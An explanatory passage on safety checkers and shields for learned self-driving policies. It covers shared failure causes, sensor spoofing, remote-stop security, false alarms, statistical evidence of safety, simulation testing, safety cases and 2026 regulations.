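Retraining can increase the overlap. In the example above, the policy makes 100 errors per million cases, ten of which the checker can't detect. Suppose engineers retrain the policy on errors that the checker caught and eliminate 80 of them. The policy now makes only 20 errors per million, but half of them have the common cause, so the number that get through falls by only about 7%, from 10.9 to 10.1 per million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warned that researchers need to better understand how the changing failures of a learning driver interact with its safety subsystems.

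A checker with its own sensor and a much simpler task would share fewer causes of failure with the policy. For example, it could use lidar to detect anything solid in the car's path, without having to recognise it. This checker would stop for an unfamiliar object but would not keep the car out of an empty closed lane.

### False sensor readings

An attacker can deliberately create a common cause of failure, so failure rates from ordinary driving are a poor measure of the risk. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which describes a way to test cars with false perceptions, cites earlier research on physical attacks that hide an object from both camera and lidar.

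False readings can also make the car detect an obstacle that isn't there. A shield that relies on its sensors will then brake as designed, and its proof of safety does not protect the car from being hit from behind.

The defences against these two attacks conflict. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to deceive both sensors to hide one but only one sensor to invent one. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the reverse is true. Requiring agreement also makes the car miss more real obstacles when there is no attack. In the data from Cao and colleagues, at least one detector missed 29% of objects within 10 m, while both missed 5.2%.

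Checking readings over time partly avoids this conflict. Real objects move continuously, block the view of whatever is behind them and usually show up on more than one sensor. But a real object can also appear suddenly, such as a child running out from behind a van, so the car can't wait long for confirmation.

### Who can stop the car?

Anyone who can send a remote stop command can leave a car standing in traffic. The car should therefore verify who sent the command and that it is recent, so that nobody can reuse an old one. But every check can also reject a legitimate user, such as a firefighter who urgently needs to stop a car but whose credentials have expired.

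Limiting what a command can do makes this conflict easier to manage. A command that only starts the car's own procedure for reaching a minimal risk condition gives an impostor less power than one that steers the car directly. Stopping a whole fleet could require a second person's approval, even if stopping one car is made easy. Restarting a car needs stricter checks than stopping it because someone may be underneath it.

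Designers also have to decide what the car should do when it loses its connection to the remote stop. Anyone who disrupts the radio link can stop a car that halts at once, or disable the remote stop on a car that drives on indefinitely. A car could instead continue for a limited time and then look for a suitable place to stop. A physical stop control on the vehicle works without a network, and a passer-by who misused it would affect only one car.

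### The cost of false alarms

Even a very accurate checker can be wrong most of the times it intervenes. With the earlier figures, the policy makes 100 dangerous errors per million cases and the checker catches 99. If it also rejects one safe action in 1,000, it makes about 1,000 needless interventions, so 91% of its interventions are mistakes. For half its interventions to be correct, it could reject only about one safe action in 10,000.

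Needless braking can cause a crash. Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for a false obstacle, and a driver 30 m behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the first at a relative speed of 12 m/s. Frequent false warnings also lead a human supervisor to ignore real ones, and engineers come under pressure to make the checker less sensitive.

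*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes judging a monitor by the safety it adds, the danger that remains, and how much it reduces the system's availability. It also points out that some perception errors are more dangerous than others. If the car overlooks a pedestrian standing on the pavement, an emergency stop may do more harm than the error.

The response can also match the strength of the evidence. If the car is doing 20 m/s and something might be in the road, slowing gently to 18 m/s shortens its braking distance at 8 m/s² from 25 m to about 20 m. The driver behind has time to adjust, and if there is no obstacle, the car has lost only a second or so.

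## How much evidence would show that a safety layer works?

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet could drive 100 million miles without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. A company can calculate how far its cars must drive to support a given claim, but the result applies to the whole vehicle, so measuring the safety layer's contribution takes a different kind of test.

### The rule of three

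Suppose a fleet has λ deaths per mile, at a constant rate and independently of each other. The probability of driving N miles without a death is e^(−λN). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

If human drivers have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, then by the statistical rule of three, a fleet must drive about 250 million miles (400 million km) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

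The latest full-year American rate is a little lower: NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025, which raises the distance to about 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026, or 294 million miles, but the rate usually rises later in the year. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) estimates 1.12 for the same six months.

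The benchmark also depends on where the cars drive. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimated 1.55 deaths per 100 million miles in Arizona and 0.49 in Massachusetts. Showing that the cars match those rates would take 194 million miles in Arizona and 612 million in Massachusetts.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far vehicles would have to drive to support each of three claims. It used American crash rates from 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

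| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone. Fleets have since grown. At the same pace, 4,500 cars, about the number in Waymo's latest recalls, would need just over three months and about 11 years to cover those distances.

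Real fleets have driven less than that. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's first 200 million miles, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. Comparisons with human drivers therefore have to rely on more frequent events, such as crashes that cause injuries.

A fleet can also fail the test by bad luck. Over 273 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of having no deaths. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After one death, the limit rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the fleet needs 431 million miles to support the same claim.

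### What an update does to the record

The rule of three assumes the rate stays the same, but companies keep changing their software. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks, so each release covers 24 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the upper limit on the death rate for that release is 12.5 per 100 million miles, about 11 times the rate for human drivers.

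Adding up the miles from every release gives an average for past software. That average applies to the latest release only if the latest update made nothing worse. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, began with an update.

Earlier evidence still counts. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who worked on a follow-up to RAND's study, recommends asking how much safe driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose a new release has a rate of either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles. If engineers were 90% sure of the lower rate before release, 24 million miles without a death would make them 96% sure. If they were 50% sure, the same miles would make them 75% sure. The researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, even with later methods that allow for changes in the car.

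If an update changes the driving policy but not the safety layer, any proof about the layer that assumes nothing about the policy still holds. The layer's record on the road is less reliable evidence after the update, because the new policy can take the car into situations the layer has rarely had to handle.

### Why counting interventions misleads

During testing, a disengagement occurs when the automated system gives up control or the safety driver takes over. As with takeovers during training, a lower count doesn't prove that the policy has improved, because the company may have chosen easier streets. Developers can analyse each case afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed, as Kalra and Paddock noted, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

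Counting a safety layer's interventions has a similar problem. The checker in the earlier false-alarm example catches 99 of 100 dangerous errors but intervenes about 1,100 times, mostly by mistake. A checker that catches only 50 of those errors and blocks ten safe actions intervenes 60 times, but it misses 50 dangerous errors instead of one.

### With the layer and without it

A rate of one crash per million miles could come from a policy that would otherwise crash twice, with a layer that prevents half of its crashes. It could also come from a policy that would otherwise crash 100 times, with a layer that prevents 99% of them. To tell these apart, engineers need to know

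effectiveness = 1 − (crash rate with the layer) / (crash rate without it)

Engineers can test the layer in a simulator, since no responsible company would switch it off in driverless cars to see how often they crash without it. They can run each scene twice from the same starting point, once with the layer and once without. They need to count the crashes the layer causes as well as those it prevents. Guan and Li's correction, for example, made 117 unsafe scenes safe but 13 safe ones unsafe. The simulated traffic must also react to the car, or the test will misjudge the risk that sudden braking creates for the car behind.

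If the policy came to rely on a shield during training, this comparison exaggerates the benefit of including a shield in the design. To measure that benefit, engineers should also test a policy trained without one.

Engineers can test a new layer on the road in shadow mode. The layer receives live sensor data and logs what it would have done, but it can't affect the controls, and a safety driver or an existing layer protects the car. If the new layer would have braked hard and the car drove on without trouble, that was probably a false alarm. If the safety driver had to brake for a pedestrian and the new layer would have done nothing, that was a miss. Engineers still need a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the new layer had braked.

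A safety layer that is already active can log every action it rejects. Engineers can then simulate what each rejected action would have caused and estimate the crash rate without the layer, though the estimate would be only as accurate as the simulation.

The rule of three also applies to the layer, with dangerous errors in place of miles. If a layer catches 300 dangerous errors in a row, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1%. If the policy makes one such error every 100,000 miles, collecting 300 takes 30 million miles. As the policy improves, these errors become rarer, so testing the layer on the road takes longer.

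### Evidence from emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is a simple safety layer for human drivers, and researchers can compare millions of cars with and without it. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American government, that covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. According to PARTS (2025), cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle in front, and the reduction reached 52% in newer models. Cars with a version that detects pedestrians had only 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles.

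F&I and Showroom's *Automatic brakes cut crashes, studies say* describes an older Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 43% fewer rear-end crashes for pickup trucks with emergency braking.

Such comparisons can mislead if the owners of equipped cars drive fewer miles or drive more carefully. Researchers can correct for differences in mileage by using crashes that the brakes can't affect. Suppose unequipped cars run into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times another driver hits them while they are stationary, and equipped cars do so only 51 times. This suggests a 49% reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead, even if the equipped cars drive fewer miles.

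The results transfer only partly to learned driving policies. Emergency braking can compensate when a human driver looks away, because its sensors still monitor the road. A learned policy doesn't look away, but it may share sensors with the safety layer, in which case both can miss the same hazards. A policy can also come to depend on the layer during training, whereas many people learned to drive in cars without emergency braking. A shield may also correct steering and speed long before a collision is close, which can cause problems that last-second braking does not.

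A company could test a new version of its safety layer by installing it in a randomly chosen half of its fleet, keeping the old version in the other half, and comparing the two groups. Serious crashes would be too rare to give a quick answer, but hard braking and near misses would give earlier evidence.

### Making rare dangers common

Accelerated testing fills a simulator with dangerous events and then corrects for how rare they are in real traffic. The method, called importance sampling, estimates the crash rate as

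estimate = (1/n) Σ w_i·c_i

where n is the number of simulated drives and c_i is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is the probability of that drive's events in real traffic divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose one real drive in 10,000 includes a dangerous cut-in, and the car crashes in 1% of these. The crash rate is then one in a million drives. If every simulated drive includes such a cut-in, each crash is given a weight of 1/10,000. Running 10,000 such drives produces about 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of the crash rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value. Ordinary simulated driving would need about 100 million drives to produce as many crashes.

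The estimate's accuracy depends on the simulator and the assumed frequencies. If dangerous cut-ins really occur in one drive in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. A danger that the simulator leaves out adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs on the road.

If the simulator and the shield are built on the same assumptions about braking power and the limits on other drivers' behavior, a correctly implemented shield will get a perfect score. Such a test can find programming errors but can't show whether the assumptions are true. Engineers need to use measurements from real vehicles to vary the grip, delays and sensor errors beyond the range the shield was designed for.

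### Building a safety case

No single test covers everything, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. For a shield that prevents collisions, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
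|---|---|
| The shield permits only safe actions if its model is right | Mathematical proof |
| The brakes are as strong and fast as the model assumes | Track tests on dry and wet roads |
| Perception detects obstacles in time | Labelled recordings and shadow-mode logs |
| Other road users stay within the assumed limits | Recorded traffic |
| The car can stop safely after a fault | Tests with deliberate faults |

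The proof supports only one of these claims, so a better proof won't make up for weak evidence about perception. The manufacturer also chooses what to include in the argument, so an independent reviewer has to look for dangers that the manufacturer left out.

The industry standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as sun glare blinding a camera. UL 4600, another industry standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address.

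### What regulators require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible, and monitor their vehicles after release. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety-relevant data. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

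This gives manufacturers some freedom to decide what counts as a competent driver. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would ask them to explain how they apply the standard. For example, they could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly.

For fallback behaviour, the rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which resembles the minimal risk condition. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains that a system which relies on a human fallback must reach this condition by itself if the person doesn't respond. According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules specify when the vehicle must reach this condition but not how. Under that guidance, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on.

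Monitoring may miss some bad stops. SAE points out in a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition but not a stop in an unsafe place. A car that stops across the entrance to a fire station could therefore count as a successful fallback.

The United States has not yet adopted the global rules into law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting them, and can give notice if it decides it can't. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve the driving software before release. NHTSA does require reports of certain crashes, and NHTSA (2026) has asked to continue this reporting for three more years with fewer demands on companies.

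Under California's 2026 permit rules, a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and that applicants must submit a safety case covering hardware, software and operational readiness. Heavy trucks therefore need a million test miles before deployment, up to 400,000 of which can come from comparable conditions elsewhere, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

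These distances are too short to establish that a vehicle is safe. After 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is six per 100,000 miles, about 30 times the human rate of reported crashes in RAND's study. A million miles without a crash would still leave the limit at about 1.6 times that rate. The California DMV now also requires data on the miles that vehicles travel, which regulators need to turn crash counts into rates.
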